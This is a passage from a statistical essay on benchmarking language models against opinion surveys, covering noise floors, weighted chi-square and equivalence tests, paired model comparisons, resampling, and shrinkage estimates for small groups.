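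In another test, simulating the noise prevented a false conclusion about people. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether the effects of two traits on opinion add up. For each pair of traits, they compared two predictions of how people with both traits differ from the population: the sum of the two single-trait differences, and whichever single-trait difference matched better. Among groups of at least 100, the sum matched better in only 44.4 percent of cases, which without the simulation would suggest that the effects do not add up.

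They then simulated surveys of a population in which the effects add up exactly, and the sum was still the better prediction only 49.3 percent of the time. The other prediction has an advantage because it is chosen after the fact as the better match, which lets it fit the noise. The effects in real groups therefore came close to adding up exactly. GPT-4o-mini reached 9.3 percent in the same test, far below the 29.7 percent possible given its noisier answers.

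Noise can also put models ahead of people in a combined score. On the full five-part score that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use, a second sample of 100 employees averaged 0.79. Eight language models scored higher, with MiniMax M2.7 at 0.84. The second human sample scored only 0.56 on the part that compares the estimated effect of attitudes on work performance through engagement, and 0.53 on the part that compares differences between demographic groups. Both parts vary greatly even between samples of real people, so a model can beat the human sample on them by chance. On the distribution part, which a sample of 100 people measures well, every model scored lower than the human sample.

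Randomness in a model's own answers can also improve its score, because random answers weaken every correlation, which helps when the model's correlations are too strong. In the persona study, some simpler methods had a correlation error as low as 1.46, better than the 1.68 of Bang and colleagues' proposed method. But when asked the same question twice, the people these simpler methods simulated gave answers only 33 to 59 percent as stable as those of real people. When the researchers made these simulated people about as consistent as real ones, the error rose to between 2.24 and 2.54.

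### Why the ratios cannot be ranked

The table shows the main results. Each limit is for a perfect model that answers in the same form as the tested model.

| Study | Model | Measure | Model's error | Limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* | Llama-3-70B, trained on surveys | Wasserstein distance | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Rennard and Xypolopoulos, one trait | GPT-4o | TV | 0.171 | 0.040 | 4.3 |
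| Rennard and Xypolopoulos, two traits | GPT-4o | TV | 0.188 | 0.060 | 3.1 |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | Best of the language models | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 (about 3 as a distance) |
| Bang and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, adjusted to human answer shares | Error in correlations | 1.68 | 1.10 | 1.5 |

In these studies, sampling noise explains only a small part of the models' errors in answer shares, for both American adults and Lithuanian employees, and for both stated distributions and simulated individuals. In the study of norms in 90 societies discussed earlier, the best model was also far from the limit, with a correlation of 0.33 against a ceiling of 0.90. Results differ on whether newer models are closer to the limit. GPT-5.5 clearly improved on GPT-4o-mini, but in the second Lithuanian audit the newest release scored significantly lower than an earlier one in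 five of ten product lines and significantly higher in none.

The ratios can't be used to rank the models, because they depend on the size of the survey. Suppose a model's true TV distance is 0.10 for every group, on questions with four equally popular options. Applying the correction by squares in reverse gives the model's measured TV distance.

| Respondents | Noise floor | Measured distance | Ratio |
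|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.122 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.102 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 14.5 |

The same model seems closer to the limit in a small survey than in a large one. How close it seems also depends on the questions. After training, Mistral-7B's mean Wasserstein distance ranged from 0.055 on OpinionQA's questions about political types to 0.131 on those about guns. A study of only one of these topics would have found a very different ratio.

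To compare models fairly, researchers need to use the same questions, groups and method of obtaining answers, and compare the models' errors directly. They can also choose a survey so large that its noise hardly matters. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) estimated human answer shares from about 86,000 answers to ten General Social Survey questions. With roughly 8,600 answers per question, the floor for four equally popular options is only 0.007 before weighting. But the models imitated only about 100 respondents per question. If each simulated person gives one answer, the noise in the model's answers adds about 0.07 to a perfect model's distance, ten times as much as the survey noise.

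## When is one model really closer than another?

A model's measured distance from a survey could be entirely sampling noise, so a reader may ask whether the model differs from the population at all. If the survey is large enough, the answer is nearly always yes, because no current model matches a population exactly. Most readers of a ranking want to know whether model A is closer to the population than model B. That question can be easier to answer well, because both models are compared with the same survey, and the same noise affects both distances.

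### Testing for any difference

The usual test of the first question is Pearson's chi-square test of goodness of fit. It treats the model's distribution $q$ as a hypothesis about the population and adds up the squared discrepancies, each divided by the model's share:

$$X^2 = n \sum_k \frac{(\hat p_k - q_k)^2}{q_k}.$$

If the hypothesis is true and the survey is a simple random sample, $X^2$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. For a question with three options, $X^2$ would then exceed 5.99 in only about 5 percent of samples, so a researcher who finds a larger value rejects the hypothesis.

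On the bills question, the survey's shares were 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26, and the invented model's were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With 1,970 respondents, $X^2$ is 202 and the model fails by a wide margin. If the same survey shares had come from 50 people, $X^2$ would be 5.1 and the model would pass. It would still put 16 percent of people in the wrong answer category, so passing this test with few respondents is weak evidence of a match.

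### Repairing the test for weighted data

A better model, at 0.37, 0.39 and 0.24, has a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.03 from the survey. With 1,970 respondents, $X^2$ is 8.6, so this model fails the test too. But the formula assumes a simple random sample, and Pew's 2017 waves had a design effect of about 3.2, which means the survey was much noisier than a simple random sample of the same size.

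With weights or clustering, $X^2$ no longer follows a chi-squared distribution. For large samples it behaves like

$$\lambda_1 Z_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_{K-1} Z_{K-1}^2,$$

where the $Z$s are independent standard normal variables and each $\lambda$ is the design effect of some combination of the answer shares. In a simple random sample every $\lambda$ is 1. If every $\lambda$ were 1.9 on a four-option question, a perfect model would fail the uncorrected test 25 percent of the time instead of 5.

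The statisticians J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott proposed dividing $X^2$ by the average $\lambda$, which a researcher can estimate from the design effect $d_k$ of each option's share:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k (1-\hat p_k)}{q_k}\, d_k.$$

For the better model, with $d_k$ = 3.2 throughout, $\hat\lambda$ is 3.24 and the corrected statistic is 2.65. Noise alone would produce a value at least that large about 27 percent of the time, so the survey gives no good reason to reject this model. The invented model's statistic of 202 would still be far above the threshold after the same correction. Rao and Scott's second-order correction also accounts for differences between the $\lambda$s, but it requires the covariances between the answer shares.

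A third repair, from *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data Using Bootstrap Weights* (2019), needs neither design effects nor covariances. It uses the replicate weights that some survey organisations publish:

1. Compute $X^2$ for the model with the main survey weights.
2. For each set of replicate weights, recompute the answer shares $\hat p^*$ and the statistic $n\sum_k (\hat p^*_k - \hat p_k)^2/\hat p_k$.
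3. Take as the p-value the proportion of sets for which this statistic exceeds the model's $X^2$.

Step 2 compares the replicate shares with the survey's own shares rather than the model's, to measure how large the statistic gets from noise alone. *Empirical Likelihood Inference With Public-Use Survey Data* (Zhao, Rao and Wu, 2020) reports that Statistics Canada normally supplies 500 sets of replicate weights. Survey organisations usually put each set through the same non-response and calibration adjustments as the main weights, which outside researchers could not do themselves.

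In a simulation of a closely related test, of whether two survey questions are independent, the uncorrected chi-square test rejected a true hypothesis 11 percent of the time, when the intended rate was 5 percent. The first-order Rao–Scott correction did so 2 percent of the time and the bootstrap 5 percent. In samples of 500, the bootstrap also detected a weak association more often than Rao–Scott did, 38 percent of the time compared with 23 percent. Ignoring the survey design can also make a test reject too rarely. In a simulation of regression coefficients, when the design effect was below 1, the uncorrected tests rejected a true hypothesis only 1 or 2 percent of the time and found real effects less often than the corrected ones.

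### A test that almost no question passes

Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) made this kind of test part of the score in *RADIUS*, a set of measures for simulated surveys. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer survey questions as 1,000 different people, using three sets of profiles, based on social science surveys, film reviews and shopping histories. For each question they ran a chi-square test of homogeneity, the two-sample version of the test, to check whether the human and simulated answers could come from the same distribution.

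On the General Social Survey and three waves of OpinionQA, the three simulated populations passed on only 0 to 3 percent of questions, where a perfect simulation of a simple random sample would pass on about 95 percent. Pass rates this low cannot be used to rank simulations. On a wave about food and biomedicine, for example, a uniform guess passed on 5 percent of questions and the three simulations passed on none, even though the guess's mean TV of 0.37 was no better than theirs.

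One question that failed had a TV of only 0.08. Of 4,907 respondents, 53 percent chose the first of two statements and 46 percent the second. Of 999 simulated people, 45 percent chose the first and 54 percent the second, and the rest in both samples gave a third answer. With $N$ simulated people, the statistic is

$$X^2 = \sum_k \frac{(\hat p_k - \hat q_k)^2}{\bar p_k\,(1/n + 1/N)},$$

where $\hat q_k$ is the simulated share and $\bar p_k$ the share in the two samples combined. It comes to 22, against a threshold of 5.99. A design effect of 1.9 among the respondents would lower it only to about 19.

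The result depends heavily on $N$, which the researchers chose. If the simulated shares stayed exactly as they are:

| Simulated people | $X^2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | passes (p = 0.27) |
| 999 | 22 | fails |
| 10,000 | 87 | fails |

The simulation is equally far from the survey in all three rows, so a developer could raise the pass rate just by collecting fewer answers. The p-value also reflects little of the model's own randomness, because each simulated person answered at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable answer. The chance variation comes from which profiles the researchers happened to use.

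Łajewska and colleagues call the mismatch on this question negligible in size, but the simulated majority is on the wrong side, which would mislead anyone who wanted to know which statement most people prefer. RADIUS separately checks whether the simulation's most popular answer is also the survey's most popular one, or statistically tied with it. When Łajewska and colleagues reproduced another team's simulator, fine-tuning it on the World Values Survey improved TV on 82.5 percent of questions, but on 45.9 percent of those questions its most popular answer was still wrong.

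### Testing whether a model is close enough

A more useful test is whether the model is within a stated tolerance of the population. Drug regulators face the same problem with generic medicines, which only need to have nearly the same effect as the original. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and the model passes only if there is enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. A small survey then makes it harder for the model to pass, instead of easier.

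On a question with two options, a researcher can declare the model equivalent at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent confidence interval for its error lies entirely inside the tolerance. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the interval. For example, if a survey finds 52 percent agreement, the model's estimate is 50 percent, and the tolerance is 5 points either way, the interval's margin of error must be less than 3 points.

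| Respondents | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Test for any difference | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.2 to 10.2 | passes | not shown |
| 1,000 | −0.6 to 4.6 | passes | yes |
| 10,000 | 1.2 to 2.8 | fails | yes |

In the last row, the model clearly differs from public opinion, but the difference is clearly small. With a design effect of 1.9, the interval for 1,000 respondents would widen to between −1.6 and 5.6 points, and the survey would no longer be enough to establish equivalence.

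More answers from a model also make it easier to show that the model is close enough, if it is. In the RADIUS example, the gap in the share choosing the first statement was 8.1 points, with a 90 percent interval from 5.3 to 10.9. A tolerance of 10 points would not be met, because the interval extends past 10. If far more simulated people had given the same shares, the interval would shrink to between 6.9 and 9.3 points, and the tolerance would be met.

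With more than two options, the researcher must choose a distance. *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (2023) lists earlier tests for the Euclidean distance and for a smoothed version of TV. It adds a bootstrap for distances with kinks, such as TV, which has one wherever a model's share equals the true share. A cruder method uses only the triangle inequality, adding the survey's error to the measured distance. With 1,000 respondents and four equally popular options, the survey's error in TV stays below about 0.04 in 95 percent of samples. A model with known probabilities and a measured TV of 0.05 is therefore very probably within 0.09 of the population, which would satisfy a tolerance of 0.10.

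A tolerant test accepts the model unless the data show that it is further away than the tolerance, which reverses the burden of proof. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) finds that the two problems are about equally hard, because the smallest separation each can detect is the same up to a constant factor. The result in both depends on the tolerance, and a researcher who picks it after seeing the distances can make almost any model pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which looks for changes in how models behave, fixes its bounds in advance and first runs its tests on two samples from the same model, where the right answer is "no difference".

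### Why the noise cancels between two models

Let $a$ and $b$ be the distributions of two models on the same question. Expanding the squares gives the difference between their squared distances from the survey:

$$\sum_k (\hat p_k - a_k)^2 - \sum_k (\hat p_k - b_k)^2 = \sum_k (a_k^2 - b_k^2) - 2\sum_k \hat p_k (a_k - b_k).$$

Each squared distance contains the term $\sum_k \hat p_k^2$, which noise makes too large on average. This is why even a perfect model has a distance above zero. Subtracting one model's squared distance from the other's cancels this term and leaves an expression that is linear in the survey's shares $\hat p_k$. Its mean depends only on the mean of each $\hat p_k$, which is $p_k$ if the survey is unbiased. The measured difference therefore equals the true difference on average, with 20 respondents as well as with 20,000, and there is no need to estimate or subtract a noise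 floor.

The same happens with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the survey from each model:

$$\sum_k \hat p_k \ln\frac{\hat p_k}{a_k} - \sum_k \hat p_k \ln\frac{\hat p_k}{b_k} = \sum_k \hat p_k \ln\frac{b_k}{a_k}.$$

Let $\hat p$ be the survey's distribution of answers and $q$ a model's. The survey's entropy cancels when we subtract one model's Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, q)$, from another's. The difference is then linear in $\hat p$, provided both models give some probability to every answer that anyone chose. Differences in the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \hat p)$, or in the Jensen–Shannon divergence are not linear in $\hat p$. For ordered scales, squared gaps between cumulative shares also give a linear difference.

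Noise still makes the difference vary from one survey to the next. Suppose that 54 percent of the population agree with a statement, model A says 50 percent, model B says 56, and a pollster asks 1,000 people. Model B is closer, at 2 points from the truth instead of 4. The difference between the squared distances is

$$2(\hat p - 0.50)^2 - 2(\hat p - 0.56)^2 = 0.24\,(\hat p - 0.53),$$

so B comes out ahead whenever the survey finds more than 53 percent. The mean difference is 0.0024, which is exactly the true one. Its standard error is 0.24 × 0.0158, or 0.0038. The better model leads by only 0.63 standard errors, and it would lose in about 26 percent of surveys. Using Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the same 0.63.

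Over 40 independent questions like this one, the lead grows by a factor of √40 to 4.0 standard errors, or to 2.9 with a design effect of 1.9. A lead has to be 2.8 standard errors to have an 80 percent chance of being detected at the 5 percent level, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos use the same figure for their own comparisons. Reaching it would take about 20 such questions with a simple random sample of respondents, or 37 with the design effect.

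This cancellation removes the survey's noise but not its bias, which can still make the wrong model look closer. The models' sampling noise does not cancel either. If each model's distribution comes from counting 100 answers, sampling noise adds 0.0075 on average to the squared distance for a model that spreads its answers evenly over four options, but adds nothing for a model that always gives the same answer. The researcher has to subtract each model's sampling variance from its squared distance before comparing the models.

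### How total variation can pick the wrong model

TV and Wasserstein distance use absolute values, so sampling noise cancels only roughly when two models are compared. In the two-option example, B's true lead in TV is 2.0 points. The mean measured lead is 1.9 points with 1,000 respondents and 0.9 with 100, because noise raises the better model's distance more.

With two options, sampling noise shrinks the closer model's average lead without reversing it. With more options, the closer model can have the higher average measured TV. Suppose two options have 45 percent support each and two have 5 percent each. Model A overestimates one popular option by 2.5 percentage points and underestimates the other by the same amount. Model B makes the same kind of error on the two rare options, but by 2 points. Their true TVs are 0.025 and 0.020, so B is closer. With 1,000 respondents, however, the mean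 measured TVs are 0.031 for A and 0.033 for B. This happens because the survey's shares are noisier for the popular options, so A's errors add less to its measured TV than B's errors add to B's.

Averaging over many questions of this kind would make the wrong ranking look more and more certain. The squared distances are 0.00125 and 0.0008, and their difference survives the noise intact. (Kullback–Leibler divergence puts A ahead even when the population's shares are known, because it treats an error on a rare option as more serious. That is a disagreement about what counts as close, and no amount of data would settle it.)

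A reasonable practice is to report TV, which is easy to interpret, and to base the test on squared distance. If the two measures disagree about which model is closer, the lead is unreliable.

### What could have come out differently

A measured lead depends on at least four things that might have been otherwise:

- the questions in the benchmark
- the people who answered the survey
- the answers drawn from each model
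- the wording of the prompt

The most common test is a paired t-test, which accounts mainly for uncertainty from the choice of questions. For each question $j$, the researcher computes the difference $d_j$ between the two models' scores, then divides the mean difference by its standard error, $s_d/\sqrt J$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_j$ over the $J$ questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for language models because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across 100 questions and a correlation of 0.8 with the other model's. A mean difference of 0.02 is then 3.2 standard errors with pairing and 1.4 without it.

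Comparing two separate confidence intervals discards this information. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether models combine two traits. A single trait explained the error better in 79.1 percent of cases for GPT-5.5 (interval 78.3 to 79.9) and in 77.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 (interval 77.0 to 78.7). The intervals overlap, yet the 1.3-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors even if the two results are treated as independent. Both models answered for the same groups on the same questions, so a paired test would probably be more precise.

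A paired t-test over questions has a blind spot when the same people answered all of them. Write $\sigma_\delta^2$ for the variance of the true differences between questions, $\sigma_e^2$ for the noise variance on one question, and $\rho$ for the average correlation between the noise on one question and on another. The variance of the mean difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{J}\,\big[1 + (J-1)\rho\big].$$

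If model A gives more conservative answers than model B on every question, a sample with too many conservatives favours A on every question. All the $d_j$ then shift together and their spread does not increase, so the t-test does not account for the shift. If A is more conservative on some questions and less so on others, the errors largely cancel and $\rho$ is near zero.

On the 40 questions in the example, even a small correlation of $\rho = 0.05$ reduces the lead from 4.0 standard errors to 2.3, or to 1.7 with a design effect of 1.9. A paired t-test would still give about 4.1, or 3.0 with the design effect.

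### Resampling people and questions together

The correlation is easy to account for with squared distance. The difference between two models' squared distances from the survey is linear in the survey's shares, so it is also an average over respondents. Someone who chose option $k$ on question $j$ contributes $-2(a_{jk} - b_{jk})$, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. Averaging each person's contributions over all the questions gives one number per respondent, and the standard error of the weighted mean of these numbers includes every correlation between questions.

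A joint bootstrap is more general, because it also covers the questions and the models' own randomness:

1. Draw respondents at random with replacement, keeping all of each person's answers together, and recalculate the weights. Where there are replicate weights, use one set of them instead.
2. Draw questions with replacement, or whole topics if related questions tend to favour the same model.
3. For each model, draw one of its repeated runs, or draw with replacement from its individual answers.
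4. Compute the mean difference between the two models' scores.
5. Repeat several thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

If panel members took part in several waves, step 1 has to draw people from the whole panel and include their answers from every wave.

The procedure is conservative because drawing both respondents and questions counts the question-specific part of the respondent noise about three times. In the example with 40 questions and a correlation of 0.05, the standard error is about 28 percent too large. For TV, the resampled differences also tend to be smaller than the original one, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. Squared distance also avoids this shrinkage, as long as the researcher corrects for the noise in each model's own answers.

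Rennard and Xypolopoulos resampled whole waves instead, drawing 15 Pew waves with replacement 10,000 times. This keeps together questions that share a topic, a period and a set of respondents. Fifteen is a small number of units for a bootstrap, so they also tried randomly flipping the sign of each wave's deviation from the average, which gave similar intervals. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 they had only two waves, so they resampled 143 questions.

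Many people answered more than one wave. On average, two waves shared 60 percent of their respondents. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos split the waves into two sets to confirm their results, 84 percent of the people in the smaller set were also in the other. They therefore describe their intervals as covering new sets of questions and new survey dates, but not new samples of people.

Randomness in the models' answers often matters least in a large benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's stated distributions for a single question varied considerably between runs, but its mean error over all groups and questions varied by less than 0.001. This randomness would matter much more in a benchmark with only a few questions.

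A researcher who asks each of 40 questions in five wordings gets 200 results but still has only 40 questions, so treating the results as independent would make the standard error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. The same paper cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small. If so, a reported lead of 4 standard errors would be only 1.6 to 2.4 correct standard errors.

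### What the interval is about

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions, and notes that only the first matters when the set of questions is fixed. Surveys add a third source of noise, the choice of respondents, so one model's lead over another can have several correct confidence intervals, depending on which sources are included.

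| What the researcher resamples | What the interval is about |
|---|---|
| Model answers | The same questions and the same survey results, if the models ran again |
| Model answers and respondents | The whole population's answers to the same questions |
| Model answers and questions | Similar questions put to the same respondents |
| Model answers and waves | Other topics and dates in the same survey programme |
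| Model answers, questions and respondents | Similar questions put to new people from the same population |

Someone who needs a model for ten particular policy questions should use the second row, because the comparison only has to hold for those questions. The last row is for claims that one model represents Americans better than another in general.

Even then, "similar questions" is a vague population. Pew chooses topics, such as guns or science, and writes several questions about each, rather than drawing questions at random from all those it could ask. An interval based on 500 OpinionQA questions therefore describes other questions Pew might have written on those topics. A model's lead could easily be different on housing or sport.

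Accounting for the grouping of questions by topic can widen the interval considerably. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests with related questions and found that the correct standard error of a single model's score was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignored the groups. The effect is usually smaller for a difference between two models, because the difficulty of a topic that is hard for both cancels out. The effect remains when one model's advantage is concentrated in a few topics.

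### Comparing many models

Benchmarks usually compare more than two models. With $M$ models there are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, and each test at the 5 percent level adds another chance of a false result. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six pairwise tests produced at least one false winner 19 percent of the time.

The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, lowered this to 4 percent. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Another option is to test first whether all the models are equal, using an analysis of variance with the question as a factor, and to compare pairs only if that test is significant.

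On real data, Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three was no longer significant under a slightly different and equally defensible analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

In RADIUS, Łajewska and colleagues also use paired t-tests over questions to compare each simulation with the best one on each measure. Their main table contains more than 60 such comparisons, each at the 5 percent level, so about three would appear significant even if nothing differed. The table's significance marks are also easy to misread, because they only compare each simulation with the best one. On the General Social Survey, the best mean TV was 0.25, from a baseline that used no information about the questions. The simulation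 based on shopping histories had 0.34, which was significantly worse than the baseline, and the one based on social surveys had 0.31, which was not. The table does not test whether the difference between 0.31 and 0.34 is significant.

On survey benchmarks, the correction can determine whether a lead counts as significant. The eight models that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested form 28 pairs, which raises the Bonferroni threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.1. The lead of 2.9 in the example with 40 independent questions and a design effect of 1.9 would then not be significant. The 37 models in the first Lithuanian audit form 666 pairs, and the threshold is nearly 4.0. Researchers can keep the threshold lower by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. A researcher who only wants to compare one new model with seven existing ones makes seven tests, so the threshold is 2.7 and the same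 lead of 2.9 would be significant.

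## Can a model be closer to the population than the survey is?

The noise floor limits how well a model can score against a survey, but not how close the model can be to the population. The survey's figures usually differ somewhat from the population's, and a model with a smaller error than the survey's estimates public opinion more accurately.

Suppose a group is split 50–50 on a question and a pollster asks 100 of its members. The survey's figure is off by 4.0 points on average. A model that is 2 points off is twice as close to the population as the survey is on average, but the model's average distance from the survey is 4.3 points, more than double its true error.

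In squared distance, a model is closer to the population than the survey is, on average, if its squared error is smaller than the survey's variance. Sampling noise adds that variance to the model's squared error, so the measured squared distance between such a model and the survey averages less than twice the variance. A second survey of the same size would average twice the variance. For total variation distance (TV), the threshold is roughly √2, or 1.41, times the noise floor.

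No model in the previous section reached this threshold on answer shares, since the lowest ratio to the floor was 1.8. GPT-4o's error for groups with two traits is about 0.178 after correcting for the noise by squares. A raw sample of 15 people typically has the same error on a question with four equally popular options, so a poll of 30 members of such a group would be more accurate than GPT-4o.

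### Borrowing information for a group of 30

An estimate taken directly from 30 respondents is easy to improve on without a language model. Suppose a survey of 5,000 people includes 30 Black Republicans, and 19 of them, or 63 percent, agree with a statement. If the true share is near one half, this estimate has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points.

The other respondents also provide information about Black Republicans. Suppose 50 percent of the whole sample agree, as do 58 percent of the 500 Black respondents and 40 percent of the 1,455 Republicans. Black respondents are 8 points above the average and Republicans are 10 points below, so adding both differences to the average predicts 48 percent for Black Republicans. This prediction uses data from far more people than the Black Republicans alone, and its sampling error is only about 2.3 points before weighting.

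It can be wrong for another reason, which is that Black Republicans may not think as the sum suggests. If they typically depart from it by 4.5 points, the prediction's total error is about 5 points. The best estimate is then a compromise between the prediction $m$ and the survey's figure $\hat p$:

$$\hat\theta = \lambda \hat p + (1-\lambda)\, m, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

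where $\tau$ is the typical error of the prediction and $\sigma$ the standard error of the survey's figure. Here $\lambda$ is 25/(25 + 83), or 0.23, and the estimate is 51.5 percent. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the group's figure towards the prediction. Its typical error is 4.4 points, less than half that of the 30 answers alone. A prediction with an error of 5 points is worth as much as 100 respondents, so the compromise is worth 130.

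Multilevel regression, described in the section on weights, makes this calculation for every group at once. It estimates $\tau$ from how much more the groups vary around their predictions than sampling noise would cause. Post-stratification then corrects the mix of people within each group. If 22 of the 30 Black Republicans in the sample are over 50, and the regression gives 54 percent for the older ones and 46 percent for the younger ones, averaging by the sample's mix gives 52 percent. If only half of all Black Republicans are over 50, the right average is 50 percent.

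Shrinkage improves the estimates on average but not for every group. If a group's true figure is 20 points from its prediction, shrinkage would pull its estimate 15 points in the wrong direction. Under the assumptions above, the raw figure is more accurate for groups whose true figure is more than about 11.5 points from their prediction, or roughly one group in 50. Thirty answers are too few to identify those groups reliably.

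A language model trained on the results of thousands of polls could in principle pool information similarly. To be useful for these 30 people, it would have to beat the regression's 4.4 points, not just the raw sample's 9.1. Rennard and Xypolopoulos likewise argue that researchers should compare simulated respondents with multilevel regression and post-stratification.

### Adding up a survey's own results

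The same researchers' additive predictions, which had a mean TV of 0.062 from the real answers of two-trait groups, use part of this approach. For a group with traits $A$ and $B$, they predicted each answer share as

$$\max(p_A + p_B - p_{\text{pop}},\ 0)$$

and rescaled the shares to sum to one. GPT-4o-mini's direct answers for these groups had a mean TV of 0.238. When the researchers fed its answers for the single traits into the same formula, the error was 0.247. The accuracy therefore comes from the survey's figures for single traits, which GPT-4o-mini does not reproduce.

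A second measure confirms that the effects of two traits on real opinions nearly add up. The researchers expressed each two-trait group's difference from the population as a weighted sum of the differences for the two single-trait groups. The median weight was 0.95 for each trait, and exact addition would give weights of 1.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe the prediction's 0.062 as below the human noise floor, but the floor they use is the unconverted split-half distance of 0.120. The converted floor is 0.060, so the prediction is at the limit, not below it. The prediction also benefits from the overlap between each group and the larger groups it belongs to, though often only slightly. In the example above, the 30 Black Republicans are 6 percent of the Black respondents and 2 percent of the Republicans, so the prediction contains about 7 percent of the group's own sampling error. The overlap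 is much larger for a group such as White Protestants, who make up most Protestants.

A cross-fitted check removes the overlap. The researchers split the respondents at random, computed the single-trait and population shares from one half, and used them to predict the two-trait groups in the other half. The mean TV between prediction and group was 0.106, compared with 0.134 between the two halves of the same group. On average, then, the shares for Black people, Republicans and the general public in one half predicted a group such as Black Republicans in the other half better than that group's own shares from the first half did.

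The prediction did not beat the noise limit. A perfect model would be 0.134/√2, or 0.095, from a half, and the prediction was slightly further away, at 0.106. But the prediction may well be closer to the population than the survey is. Subtracting the square of the noise from the square of the prediction's distance leaves an error of about 0.048, compared with 0.067 for the raw answers of the whole group. If so, a prediction based on single-trait results from half of the respondents describes these groups better than the survey answers of all their members.

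The size of this advantage is uncertain because 0.134 matches the paper's figure for a single wave about crime and personal worries, while the average over all 15 waves is 0.120. If 0.120 is the right comparison, the prediction's error is about 0.063 and the raw sample's is 0.060, so they are about equally accurate. Even then, combining the two would give a better estimate than either alone.

### How many respondents is a model worth?

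Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, express a language model's accuracy as a number of people. They picture the model as a hidden pool of $\kappa$ real people drawn at random from the population, one of whom supplies each simulated answer. Asking such a model often enough reveals exactly what the people in the pool think, but nothing about anyone outside it.

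The method needs a set of calibration questions that real people have already answered. For questions with two options, it works like this:

1. Have the model simulate many answers to each calibration question.
2. For each number $k$, compute a confidence interval from the first $k$ simulated answers to each question.
3. Count the share of questions on which the survey's figure lies outside the interval.
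4. Keep the largest $k$ for which this share is at most $\alpha/2$, both at $k$ and at every smaller number.

The interval in step 2 is

$$\bar y_k \pm z_{\alpha/2}\, s_k \sqrt{\frac{C}{k}},$$

where $\bar y_k$ is the share of simulated people who chose the first option, $s_k$ is the standard deviation of their answers, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval ($\alpha$ = 0.05). $C$ is a widening factor greater than 1.

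With few simulated answers, the interval is wide enough to include almost any result. As $k$ grows, the interval narrows around the model's figure and eventually excludes the survey's. If a model puts a share at 60 percent and the true share is 50 percent, an interval with $C$ = 2 excludes the true share after about 184 answers. If the true share is 40 percent, this happens after about 46 answers. A large $k$ is therefore a sign of an accurate model.

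The threshold is $\alpha/2$ rather than $\alpha$ because the method uses survey figures in place of the unknown true shares. Suppose an interval lies entirely above the true share. The survey's figure is about equally likely to fall above or below the true share, and whenever it falls below, the interval misses it too. The method therefore detects at least about half of the true misses. If it finds misses on at most 2.5 percent of questions, the true rate should be at most about 5 percent.

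Without the widening factor, an interval centred on a wrong figure could not include the truth 95 percent of the time for any $k$. The factor can also be read as the number of times each person in the pool answers. If 50 people each answer twice, the 100 answers contain only 50 people's opinions, so $k/C$ estimates the size of the pool. Huang and colleagues use $C$ = 2 and report that other values changed the estimate for GPT-5 mini by less than 2.

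Their guarantee applies to a new question drawn at random from the same source as the $m$ calibration questions. If the survey's errors are equally likely in both directions, the chosen interval includes the true share $\mu$ with probability

$$P(\mu \in I) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sqrt{2/m}.$$

The calibration on OpinionQA used 231 of 385 questions. The last term is then 0.093, so an interval meant to be right 95 percent of the time is guaranteed to be right only about 86 percent of the time. In tests on the remaining questions, the miss rates were close to or below the target. The guarantee holds only on average over questions of the same kind as the calibration questions, so it does not extend to topics they do not cover.

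They tested eight models released between 2022 and 2025. On OpinionQA, the models estimated the average opinion of Americans on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o did best with a $k/C$ of about 58, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the second task, the models estimated the share of pupils aged 11 to 14 who would correctly answer each of 412 mathematics questions from an online learning platform. On this task, $k/C$ was around 20 or lower for all the models.

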